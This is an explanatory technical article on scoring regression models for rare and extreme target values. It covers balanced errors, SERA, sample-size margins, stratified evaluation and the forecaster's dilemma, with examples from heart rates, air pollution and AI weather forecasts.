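A balanced MAE of 242 for PM10 and one of 5.2 for heart rate can't be compared, because they are in different units. Puetz and colleagues therefore divide the model's balanced MAE by that of a program which always predicts the median training value, $c$. They call the result the balanced mean absolute scaled error:

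$$\text{bMASE}=\frac{\text{bMAE of the model}}{\text{bMAE of always predicting }c}$$

In the gym class, $c$ is 100, and always predicting 100 gives a balanced MAE of 23.9 beats over the five ranges. Predicting the conditional mean gives 8.8 beats, so its bMASE is 8.8/23.9, or about 0.37. For the untreated networks of Puetz and colleagues, bMASE is 0.13 for heart rate and 0.69 for both PM10 and chemical concentration. The heart-rate network's balanced error is therefore 87% lower than that of the constant prediction, while the other two networks' errors are 31% lower.

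They summarise a model's performance over several datasets with the geometric mean of its scores. Replacing the constant with another reference would then multiply every model's summary by the same factor, leaving the ranking unchanged. With an ordinary average, the ranking could change.

A model can get a bMASE below 1 without using its inputs, because the training median is the best constant prediction for the ordinary MAE but not for the balanced one. Suppose pollution ranges from 0 to 1,000 and the training median is 80. Over evenly weighted bins, always predicting 80 gives a balanced MAE of 426, while always predicting 500 gives 250 and therefore a bMASE of 0.59. Developers could guard against this by also reporting the score of the best constant for the balanced MAE.

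Like R squared, bMASE improves when the target values are more spread out, even if the errors stay the same. Because the units cancel, readers can't tell from bMASE whether an error is acceptable. To judge that, a doctor needs the error in beats per minute.

### Relevance functions and SERA

The scores above treat all ranges as equally important. A relevance function, $\phi$, instead lets the user assign each target value an importance from 0 to 1. In Ribeiro and Moniz's method, the user specifies $\phi$ at only a few *control points*, and the software draws a smooth curve through them that doesn't overshoot.

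For nitrogen dioxide, their control points give a relevance of 0 at 3 and 40 micrograms and a relevance of 1 at 150. They work with the logarithm of the concentration, so these points lie at about 1.1, 3.7 and 5.0. Since the curve is flat at the control points, its formula between 3.7 and 5.0 is

$$\phi(y)=3u^2-2u^3,\qquad u=\frac{y-3.7}{5.0-3.7}$$

A concentration of 80 micrograms, for example, has a relevance of about 0.54.

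If nobody can supply control points, their software takes them from the data. It gives the median a relevance of 0 and the boundaries beyond which values count as outliers a relevance of 1. For the nitrogen dioxide data, the upper boundary is 116 micrograms, fairly close to 150. On three sets of PM10 measurements, from Beijing, rural Germany and Oslo, Ribeiro and Moniz found that the automatic curve matches health guidelines only if the sample does. Because the automatic method measures how unusual a value is rather than how harmful, it would treat dangerous air as irrelevant in a city where such air is normal.

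Their score, the squared error-relevance area (SERA), starts with the sum of squared errors over all cases whose relevance is at least $t$. This sum shrinks as $t$ rises from 0 to 1, and SERA is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{SERA}=\int_0^1\ \sum_{i:\,\phi(y_i)\ge t}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2\,dt$$

The integral has a simple solution. Case $i$ is part of the sum for every $t$ from 0 up to $\phi(y_i)$, and for none above it. Its squared error therefore counts over an interval of length $\phi(y_i)$:

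$$\text{SERA}=\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2\int_0^{\phi(y_i)}dt=\sum_i\phi(y_i)\,(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$$

SERA is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the relevance of its target value. Silva, Ribeiro and Moniz (2022), in *Model Optimization in Imbalanced Regression*, obtain the same relevance weights when they differentiate SERA to use it as a training loss.

Ribeiro and Moniz illustrate the need for such a score with ten invented measurements and two models. The relevance column uses the formula above:

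| True value (log) | Relevance | Absolute error, model 1 | Absolute error, model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.67 |
| 3.35 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 3.36 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 3.63 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 4.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4.16 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5.55 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 5.78 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 6.40 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.03 |

The models make the same ten errors in opposite order, so both have a mean squared error of 0.46 and an MAE of 0.40, but their SERA values are 4.5 and 0.02.

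The example also shows that SERA can ignore large errors on ordinary values. For the true value of 3.35, which is about 29 micrograms, model 2 predicts 4.61, or about 100 micrograms. SERA gives this error no weight because the relevance of every value below 40 micrograms is 0. Ribeiro and Moniz write that SERA doesn't entirely discard errors on average values, but that is true only where $\phi$ is above 0. Users who care about large overpredictions on ordinary days should set a minimum relevance, such as 0.1.

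Silva and colleagues prefer SERA to older scores because it requires no relevance threshold, and *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) makes the same point. However, SERA's control points affect how much errors in each target range count, much as a threshold would. For example, moving the upper control point from 150 to 116 micrograms gives more weight to errors on all values between 40 and 150.

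Ribeiro and Moniz trained 30 models on each of 34 datasets and selected the best model for each dataset, once by mean squared error and once by SERA. The two selections differed for 12 datasets. On average, the models selected by SERA had lower squared errors on cases with a relevance above about 0.1 and slightly higher errors on ordinary cases. They selected the models using the test data, so the advantage would probably be smaller on new data.

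A single SERA value can also hide a trade-off. In another of their comparisons, a random forest has a SERA of 416 and a model built from splines (smoothly joined curves) has 414. The forest has a much lower mean squared error (723 against 1,033), but the spline model has lower errors on cases with relevance above about 0.3. The curve of squared error against $t$ shows this trade-off, so it is worth publishing along with the SERA value.

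SERA is a sum, so doubling the size of the test set about doubles its value for the same model. SERA also increases if the test set contains more extreme cases. When Puetz and colleagues changed only the mix of test cases, the standard deviation of a model's SERA reached 52% of its mean, compared with at most 0.3% for balanced MAE. Dividing SERA by the total relevance, $\sum_i\phi(y_i)$, would remove the effect of size but not all of the effect of the mix.

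Squared errors are also less reliable than absolute errors in small groups. If nine cases have an error of 10 and one has an error of 100, the last case contributes 53% of the mean absolute error and 92% of the mean squared error. Puetz and colleagues chose absolute errors for their balanced scores for this reason.

### How many test cases does a range need?

If 1% of cases are in the rare range, collecting 100 of them takes about 10,000 random test cases. Even then the number varies by chance, typically between 80 and 120. For a range with $n$ independent cases whose absolute errors have a standard deviation $s$, the 95% margin of the MAE is approximately

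$$\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

With a standard deviation of 15, the margins are:

| Cases in the range | 95% margin of the MAE | Random test cases needed at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±9 | 1,000 |
| 50 | ±4 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±3 | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±1.5 | 40,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 10 cases, the formula also somewhat understates the margin, because the standard deviation itself is uncertain.

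Rates of large errors need even more caution. If 5 of 50 rare cases have a large error, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. If none of the 50 has one, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest false positive rate for a challenge age of 25 as 0.017 ± 0.010, a margin more than half as large as the rate. Without the margin, a reader might conclude that a competitor with a rate of 0.022 is really worse.

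Testing two models on the same cases gives a more precise comparison than testing them on different cases. Suppose both models' absolute errors have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.8, because the same cases are hard for both. The difference between their absolute errors on each case then has a standard deviation of 9.5. With 50 shared cases, the margin of error for the difference in MAE is ±2.6, compared with ±5.9 if each model were tested on a different set of 50.

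Balanced scores inherit the uncertainty of their smallest bins. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows, for classifier accuracy, that the variance of a weighted average over independent groups is the sum of each group's variance times its squared weight. In a balanced MAE every weight is $1/K$, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{bMAE})=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_k^2}{n_k}$$

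where $n_k$ is the number of test cases in bin $k$ and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of their absolute errors. Suppose nine bins have 1,000 cases each, a tenth has 4, and $s_k$ is 15 in all of them. The bin with 4 cases then accounts for 97% of the variance. The margin of the balanced MAE is ±1.5, about five times that of the ordinary MAE on the same data.

### Oversampling rare cases

When measuring the true value is expensive, random sampling spends most of the budget on common values. Developers can instead measure a larger share of the cases likely to have rare values. Because they don't yet know the true values, they can choose these cases using something related, such as a patient's diagnosis or the model's prediction.

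Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and can afford 1,000 blood tests. Dangerous potassium levels are present in 80 of the 1,000 patients with kidney disease and 20 of the other 9,000. Testing 1,000 patients at random would find about 10 patients with dangerous levels, while testing 500 from each group would find about 41.

The sample then no longer resembles the hospital, so the averages need weights. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) takes the standard solution, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey research. It divides each case's error by $\pi_i$, the probability that the sample would include that case:

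$$\widehat{\text{MAE}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients in the hospital. Each tested kidney patient represents 2 patients, and each of the others represents 18. If the MAE is 0.6 mmol/L for the tested kidney patients and 0.3 for the others, the plain average of the 1,000 tests is 0.45. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33, which is the correct estimate for the whole hospital.

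The rare-range MAE needs the same weights. Of the 41 patients with dangerous levels, about 40 have kidney disease and a weight of 2, while the remaining one has a weight of 18, nearly a fifth of the total. Because the weights are so uneven, the 41 cases are about as informative as 20 equally weighted ones, which is still twice as many as random sampling would provide. Without the weights, the estimate would look more precise but would mainly describe kidney patients.

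*Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) tested this kind of design in simulations, with equal numbers of labelled cases from two groups. Sampling by group was generally more efficient than random sampling, by an average factor of more than 1.3 in one setting and 1.6 in another. The paper also measured the bias from ignoring the weights.

The best way to divide the test budget among groups depends on which figure matters. For the overall MAE, the *Neyman allocation* gives each group a number of tests proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. If 5% of cases belong to a group with a standard deviation of 15 and the rest have a standard deviation of 3, the small group gets 21% of the tests. A balanced MAE weights the two groups equally, so its margin of error is smallest when the small group gets 83% of the tests.

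*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* also examines a way to use cases whose true values haven't been measured. Developers predict the error on every case, then use the measured cases to correct the average predicted error. This makes the estimate much more precise when the predictions are accurate. In a rare range they may well not be, because the same lack of data affects them.

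### Correlated cases

The margins above assume that each case provides new information. Ten readings from the same person don't, because a loose strap or an unusual pulse affects all of them. If each person contributes $m$ readings and the errors of two readings from one person have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent cases to which the $n$ readings are equivalent is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

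For example, 50 high heart rates, ten from each of five people, with a within-person correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 9 independent readings. The margin of error then grows from ±4 to about ±10, which is still optimistic with so few people.

Images have the same problem. The room-distance benchmark has thousands of test pixels in each distance bin, but they all come from 654 images. Neighbouring pixels often show the same wall, and the rarest distances may occur in only a few rooms. Reports should give the number of people, rooms or storms in each range as well as the number of cases. Developers can estimate a more realistic margin of error by resampling each person's readings or each room's pixels as a group.

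### Repeated training runs

Retraining a model with a different *random seed*, the number that determines its starting values and the order of its examples, gives a slightly different model. Puetz and colleagues calculated how much the MAE of each bin varied across their ten training runs per task. The MAE tended to vary more in bins with fewer cases. The rank correlation between a bin's number of cases and this variation ranged from −0.57 to −0.95 across the datasets.

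Scarce training data is a plausible cause, but it may not explain the whole pattern. Bins with few training cases usually also have few test cases. If each prediction changes a little from run to run, those changes largely cancel in an average over a thousand cases but not over two. The correlation would therefore be negative even if individual predictions were equally stable in every bin.

Results can vary enough between runs to make a comparison meaningless. For one of the tasks, estimating a racing car's sideways speed, the average balanced MAE over ten runs is 0.44, with a 95% margin of ±0.18. A new training method that scored 0.35 in one run might be no better than the original.

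A standard deviation calculated from few runs is unreliable. With ten runs and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the calculated one. With three runs, it could be between 0.5 and 6 times the calculated one.

Comparing training methods requires several runs of each, but a deployed model has only one set of trained parameters, so the relevant uncertainty comes from the limited number of test cases. The margins that Puetz and colleagues report leave out this uncertainty because all ten runs use the same test set. Variation between seeds matters for a deployed model when its developers retrain it, since the old error figures for rare target ranges may no longer apply.

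## Can sorting errors by the true value mislead?

Sorting errors by true value can make the best possible forecast look worse than a useless one. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only after an extreme event, a forecaster who always predicts extremes looks more skilful than an honest one.

### A biased forecast that wins on extremes

In their simulation of 10,000 outcomes, only a third of the variance is predictable. The perfect forecast is the predictable part of each outcome. The unconditional forecast is always 0, the long-run average. The "extremist" forecast is always the perfect forecast plus 2.5, although the outcomes have a standard deviation of only 1.

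| Forecast | MAE, all cases | MSE, all cases | MAE, highest 5% | MSE, highest 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

Over all cases, the extremist's MAE is about four times that of the perfect forecast. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64, the extremist has the lowest MAE and mean squared error (MSE).

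These high outcomes average about 2.06. On average only a third of that was predictable, so the perfect forecast averages 0.69, which is 1.37 too low. This is the usual shrinkage of a conditional mean. The extremist's forecasts for the same cases average 3.19, which is only 1.13 too high. But the extremist predicts a value above 1.64 in 93% of all cases, and most of these predictions are false alarms. False alarms can't occur among cases selected for their high outcomes, so the selection removes the cases in which the extremist does worst.

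Adding a constant $b$ to every prediction changes the MSE in the selected cases by $b^2-2bs$, where $s$ is the average shortfall in those cases, so any $b$ between 0 and $2s$ lowers it. Lerch and colleagues find that the extremist stops winning once the outcome is predictable enough, but a milder exaggerator can still win. If only 10% of the variance were unpredictable, the shortfall would be 0.21, and adding any amount up to 0.41 would lower the MSE on high outcomes.

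In the gym class, the best predictions are about 11 beats too low for people with heart rates above 130. Adding 11 beats to everyone's prediction would reduce the MSE for these people from 170 to 50 but raise it for the whole class from 69 to 190.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real forecasts. They compared four models of US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters change over time forecast both best. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters did better. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. Each selection contains only about ten quarters, so chance may have contributed.

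### The prediction that minimises a weighted error

Selecting extreme cases is a special case of weighting by the true value. Suppose a score multiplies each squared error by a weight $w(y)$. For an input $x$ and a prediction $a$, the expected score is $E[w(Y)(Y-a)^2\mid x]$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-2E[w(Y)(Y-a)\mid x]$, and setting this to zero gives the best prediction:

$$a^*=\frac{E[w(Y)\,Y\mid x]}{E[w(Y)\mid x]}$$

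This is an average of the possible true values in which each one counts in proportion to both its probability and its weight. It differs from the conditional mean by

$$a^*-E[Y\mid x]=\frac{\text{Cov}(w(Y),Y\mid x)}{E[w(Y)\mid x]}$$

If the weight rises with the true value, the best prediction is therefore higher than the conditional mean wherever the true value is uncertain.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the score counts only cases where the true value is above a threshold $t$, the best prediction is $E[Y\mid Y>t,\,x]$. In the gym class with a threshold of 130, the best prediction for somebody with a wristband reading of 100 is about 132, even though the chance that this person's heart rate is above 130 is about 1 in 6,000. This is because the score ignores the prediction if the heart rate is not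 above 130.

When the ranges are very narrow, a balanced squared error weights each case in inverse proportion to how common its true value is. This has the same effect as correcting for a shift to equally common target values, so the best prediction in the gym class is again the raw reading.

SERA uses the relevance function as the weight, which for nitrogen dioxide is 0 below 40 micrograms and 1 at 150 and above. Suppose that on 90% of days with certain weather the concentration is 30, and on the other 10% it is 150. On a log scale, the conditional mean corresponds to about 35 micrograms. The prediction with the lowest SERA is 150, because SERA gives no weight to errors on the 30-microgram days. A minimum relevance of 0.1 would lower that prediction to about 70.

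SERA is not robust to model bias when ordinary values have a relevance of zero, although *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it as a way to assess predictions of extreme values while being robust to that bias. *Robustness Evaluation of Regression Tasks with Skewed Domain Preferences* (2022) notes that SERA becomes the ordinary sum of squared errors when every value has a relevance of 1, and in that case the conditional mean is again the best prediction.

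For absolute errors, the weighting has a similar effect on the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that the best prediction is the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With narrow ranges, the reweighted distribution in the gym class is symmetric around the raw reading, so balanced MAE and balanced squared error have the same best prediction. The two measures differ for the ambiguous face. Once reweighting makes 75 and 85 equally probable, 80 gives the lowest balanced squared error, but every prediction from 75 to 85 gives the same balanced MAE. Slightly stronger evidence for the older age would move the best prediction for balanced MAE to 85.

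When the ranges are wide, balanced MAE undoes only part of the shrinkage, because all cases within a range have the same weight and the common values in each range still dominate. This is why the raw reading does better than the conditional mean when the gym report has five ranges but worse when it has three.

### Noise in the true values

The "true" value in a test set is usually a measurement with its own error. Suppose a model predicts everybody's heart rate exactly, but the device used to measure the true values has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 beats. Among people whose recorded value is 145, the actual heart rates average 100 + 0.9 × 45 = 140.5, for the same reason that people with a wristband reading of 145 average only 131. The model's correct predictions therefore look 4.5 beats too low on average at a recorded 145 and 4.5 beats too high at a recorded 55.

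The artefact adds to ordinary shrinkage. At 145, the conditional mean would seem to be 17 beats too low with this device, instead of 14 beats. Zero-mean noise in the *training* targets is less of a problem, since it leaves the conditional mean unchanged.

Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, warned doctors about this effect when testing a new device against a standard one. Let $T$ be the new measurement and $S$ the standard one, with equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$. The correlation between the difference and the standard measurement is then

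$$\text{Corr}(T-S,\,S)=-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is negative unless the devices agree perfectly, even if neither has any tendency to read low at high values. In a sample of 200 blood-pressure measurements from the finger and the arm, $\rho$ was 0.83, so the expected correlation was −0.29. The observed correlation was −0.14 when they compared the difference with the standard arm measurement, and +0.44 when they compared it with the finger measurement. The same data could therefore suggest that the finger device reads relatively low at high pressures or that it reads relatively high.

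Bland and Altman recommend plotting the difference between two measurements against their average. This works for two devices with similar variances, but it doesn't work well for predictions, because a conditional mean varies less than the true values do. In the gym class, the conditional mean's error has a correlation of −0.32 with the average of prediction and true value, so even an ideal predictor would show a downward trend.

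Repeating the reference measurement is more useful. The differences between repeats show how large the noise is, and averaging the repeats reduces it. Averaging four independent measurements per person would reduce the spurious error at a recorded 145 from 4.5 beats to 1.2.

Wrong labels distort the measured error most in rare ranges. Suppose 100 of 10,000 face photographs are labeled with the wrong age, spread evenly over 100 one-year bins. The one wrong label hardly affects the error in a bin with 300 correctly labeled photographs. But in a bin with only two, it makes up a third of the labels, so even an accurate model will have a very large measured error there.

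### Grouping by prediction

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead. For example, one can take everyone with a predicted heart rate near 130 and check whether their true heart rates average about 130. A conditional mean passes this test because it is calibrated.

A calibrated model can still be useless, so developers also need to know how much the true values differ between groups. Biegert and colleagues use a decomposition that separates the two:

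$$\text{MSE}=\text{Var}(Y)-\underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[Y\mid\hat Y]\big)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{E\big[(\hat Y-E[Y\mid\hat Y])^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

Here $E[Y\mid\hat Y]$ is the average true value among cases with the same prediction. To estimate it, they sort the cases by prediction and fit a curve to the true values that is never allowed to fall. For the gym class, where the variance of the true values is 225, the exact results are:

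| Prediction | Average true value when the prediction is 130 | Average prediction when the true value is 130 | Information | Miscalibration | MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw reading | 121 | 130 | 156 | 31 | 100 |
| Conditional mean | 130 | 121 | 156 | 0 | 69 |
| Badly fitted model | 142 | 115 | 156 | 12 | 81 |
| Always 100 | no such cases | 100 | 0 | 0 | 225 |

The raw reading, the conditional mean and the badly fitted model contain the same information, because a fixed formula can convert any one of them into another. They differ only in calibration. The badly fitted model's predictions are too low whether people are grouped by true value or by prediction, which distinguishes it from ordinary shrinkage. People with a prediction of 130 have an average true value of 142, so raising the high predictions would reduce the error without a better sensor.

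Grouping errors by prediction doesn't show how well the model predicts dangerous values, which is what a patient with one most wants to know. If a hospital's model never predicts a dangerous potassium level, there is no group of dangerous predictions to check. The patients it misses are scattered among thousands of healthy ones in the group with normal predictions, and that group could still be almost perfectly calibrated.

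Grouping by prediction also works poorly for comparing two models, because their high predictions may concern different cases. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes a weather agency that wants to know whether system B forecasts heavy rain better than system A, where B's developers see A's forecast before issuing their own. Each way of selecting the hours to score by squared error leaves room for manipulation:

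| Hours that count | How to get a better score |
| --- | --- |
| Observed rain of at least 20 mm | B forecasts the average rainfall expected *if* there is heavy rain |
| A or B forecasts at least 20 mm | B forecasts 20 mm whenever it expects this to beat A's forecast |
| Either forecast or the observation is at least 20 mm | B does the same, and otherwise forecasts 19.9 mm |
| A forecasts at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9 mm, so nobody can compare the systems |

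Training can produce the same distortions even when the developers are honest. If a team tries a hundred versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on the selected hours, it will tend to keep a version with exaggerated predictions.

### Scores that concentrate on high values

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the evaluation of single-number forecasts so that it emphasised extremes without causing the dilemma. Taggart found one. He splits the squared error at a threshold $t$ into a part for low values and a part for high values. The high part is

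$$S_t(\hat y,y)=(y-t)_+^2-(\hat y-t)_+^2-2(y-\hat y)(\hat y-t)_+$$

where $(z)_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Biegert and colleagues, who use this threshold-weighted squared error to compare weather models, write out the four cases:

| Case | True value | Prediction | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | above $t$ | above $t$ | $(\hat y-y)^2$ |
| Miss | above $t$ | below $t$ | $(y-t)^2$ |
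| False alarm | below $t$ | above $t$ | $(\hat y-t)^2+2(\hat y-t)(t-y)$ |
| Correct non-alarm | below $t$ | below $t$ | 0 |

Exaggerating a prediction never lowers the expected score. If the conditional mean is above the threshold, predicting that mean gives the lowest expected score, and if the mean is below the threshold, all predictions up to the threshold do equally well.

Taggart tested the score on 10,000 synthetic cases. System A was more accurate than system B for outcomes below 10 and less accurate for outcomes above 10. Their ordinary mean squared errors, 4.14 for A and 4.02 for B, did not differ significantly, but splitting the score showed the difference between them. The low part was 0.61 for A and 2.65 for B, and the high part was 3.53 for A and 1.36 for B.

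But the score treats misses and false alarms differently. With a threshold of 130, a miss with a true value of 140 and a prediction of 120 gets a score of 100. A false alarm with those two values swapped gets 300, although the ordinary squared error is 400 in both cases.

Taggart's interpretation of the score explains the factor of three. In it, many users each act when the prediction exceeds their own limit, as an investor buys when the predicted value exceeds the price. A user who makes the wrong choice loses the difference between the outcome and that limit. The ordinary squared error is proportional to the total loss over users with all possible limits, while the threshold-weighted version counts only users with limits above $t$. In the false alarm, users with limits between 130 and 140 act and lose 10 to 20 each, 15 on average, because the true value is 120. In the miss, the same users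 fail to act and forgo 0 to 10 each, 5 on average.

The factor is three only when the prediction and the true value are equally far from the threshold. If the value below the threshold is 110 instead of 120, the miss still scores 100 but the false alarm scores 500. Biegert and colleagues warn against interpreting the factor as an economic cost ratio, and say that the score may not suit users for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm.

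Taggart's method also gives an absolute-error version, $|(\hat y-t)_+-(y-t)_+|$, which equals 10 for both the miss at 140 and the false alarm at 140. But the best prediction under this score is the conditional median, so a model trained to predict means would again be scored on something it was not trained to predict.

Another weakness is that neither version distinguishes between predictions below the threshold. In the simulation of Lerch and colleagues, even the perfect forecast exceeds 1.64 in only 0.2% of cases. Calculated from the simulation's distributions, its expected threshold-weighted squared error is 0.0157, compared with 0.0158 for always predicting 0 and about 3.3 for the extremist. The score is much worse for the extremist, but it hardly differs between the perfect forecast and always predicting 0, which contains no information.

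A model that outputs a full distribution offers more to evaluate, since it can give an extreme outcome a 20% chance without predicting it outright. For such models Lerch and colleagues recommend the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In its simplest form it is

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_t^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. For every value $z$ above the threshold, the score compares the predicted probability with what happened. False alarms count, because a model that gives high values too much probability pays for it each time they fail to occur.

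On the US economic data, this score mostly restored the ranking the models had over all quarters. In the simulation, the extremist scored 0.575, the unconditional forecast 0.019 and the perfect forecast 0.018, so the perfect forecast was again the best, but by a small margin.

Lerch and colleagues are fairly sceptical that threshold-weighted scores add much. In their simulations, statistical tests based on these scores were not consistently better at finding the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores for full distributions. The weighted scores could even mislead when the test set contained few or no extremes. If none of 100 outcomes exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave extremes the lower probability gets the better score, even when the other forecast is closer to the truth. Using a threshold-weighted score therefore still requires enough rare cases in the test set.

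### Describing errors and ranking models

Lerch and colleagues conclude that grouping by outcome "is problematic and ought to be avoided". Researchers in imbalanced regression object to the opposite practice of scoring all examples together. *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression*, for example, argues that the mean squared error wrongly treats all examples as equally relevant. Both criticisms are correct, and they partly concern different uses of the same errors.

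Forestry offers a good reason to group errors by true value when describing them. Foresters predict the biomass of forest plots from aircraft or satellite data. In *Why ecosystem characteristics predicted from remotely sensed data are unbiased and biased*, Ståhl, Gobakken and colleagues (2024) agree that a well-fitted model is right on average for plots with the same sensor data. But a forest changes slowly, so a new survey with the same sensor tends to repeat the old error. An old stand with an unusually large biomass therefore gets a prediction that is too low every time. The average is still right because other stands with the same sensor data have less biomass than predicted, but that doesn't help the owner of the old stand.

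The same is true of a person whose heart rate is 145 at every gym class. The wristband's noise changes from class to class, but the predictions still average 131. A table of errors sorted by true value correctly describes the errors this person gets, even though the model could not have made a better prediction from the reading.

Ståhl and colleagues' advice on whether foresters should correct the predictions depends on how the predictions will be used. For single plots, they recommend the ordinary predictions, because removing the trend increases the mean squared error. They recommend considering a correction for maps that should show real variation and for plans that depend on the oldest forests.

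A complete table by true range also avoids the worst of the forecaster's dilemma. On the highest 5% of outcomes in the simulation, the extremist has an MSE of 1.6 against 2.1 for the perfect forecast. On the other 95%, the figures are about 7.2 and 0.6. The extremist's false alarms are missing from the table only if it leaves out the common range. If one model has lower errors than another in every row, it also has a lower weighted average error under any set of weights for the rows.

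Averaging can still hide false alarms in the row for common values. Suppose 9,900 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have normal potassium and 100 have dangerous levels, and a new version of the hospital's model wrongly adds 2 mmol/L to its predictions for 100 of the normal patients. The MAE in the normal range rises by at most about 0.02 mmol/L, but there are now as many false alarms as patients with dangerous levels. A table by true range should therefore also list how many predictions fell in each range and how many of those had true values outside it. *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression* describes a version of the F1 score for regression that also takes false alarms into account, by using the relevance of the predicted value as well as that of the true one.

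When no model does best in every row, ranking the models requires weighting the rows, and the weights must be justified. Under Gneiting's rule, an evaluator must either announce the score in advance or ask forecasters for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a score that suits it. He illustrates this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset. A statistician who knows and reports the true conditional mean has a mean absolute error of 0.97, while a pessimist who always predicts 0.05 has an error of 0.96. The statistician would report the median if told in advance that absolute error was the criterion, and would then have an error of 0.86.

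By this rule, an outcome-weighted score is legitimate if the developers knew about it before they built the model and the weights represent something real. The weights could represent how much harm an error does. If an error at a heart rate of 145 does more harm than the same error at 100, the model should output the value that minimises the weighted error, although nobody should interpret that value as the expected heart rate. The weights could also describe a population. Yang and colleagues state that all target values should count equally at test time in their benchmarks, so a balanced score is a fair way to rank models for that purpose, but the top-ranked model may not have the lowest error on photographs from ordinary use.

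Giving every range equal weight is a strong assumption about how much errors in each range matter. The gym report has 228 people with heart rates above 130 and 6,827 between 85 and 115, so a balanced score counts an error for one person above 130 as much as the same error for 30 people in the middle range. It also gives people below 70 the same extra weight, whether or not a low heart rate matters to anyone.

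*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) examines the corresponding assumption for yes-or-no alarms. Measures that ignore how rare an event is lead to the best decisions if the harm from a miss is roughly inversely proportional to the event's frequency, so that missing an event ten times as rare does ten times the harm. This may be realistic in fields such as financial supervision and reliability engineering, as Nikolopoulos argues, but a developer who uses equal weights elsewhere should check whether the harm really rises that fast.

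Relevance functions that software derives from the data are harder to defend as a basis for ranking models. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) presents them as a fallback for when no domain expert has defined one. An expert's weights can reflect how serious errors are at different target values, but the automatic weights reflect neither that nor any population in which someone will use the model. A ranking based on them is therefore little help in choosing which model to deploy.

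## What does the dispute over AI forecasts of record weather show?

The choice of score has decided whether AI or physics-based models rank first at forecasting record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models forecast heat, cold and wind records worse than a physics-based model does. In October, two papers found that AI models forecast heat records better. A third, co-authored by Zhang, found that either kind of model can forecast better, depending on the score.

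A physics-based weather model solves equations of motion to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Both start from an estimate of the current weather. The *lead time* is how far ahead they forecast. The physics-based model in the April study is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

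The target is the temperature or wind speed at a point on a map grid. Most grid points have no weather station, so the "true" values are estimates too. They come from an *analysis*, which combines observations with a weather model to estimate conditions everywhere on the grid. ERA5 is an analysis of past decades made with a single model version, and it is the main training data of the AI models. The HRES analysis is the estimate from which HRES starts its forecasts.

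### Records in 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a 2020 temperature as record-breaking heat if it exceeded every ERA5 temperature for the same grid point and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 record-breaking cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Each case is one grid point at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

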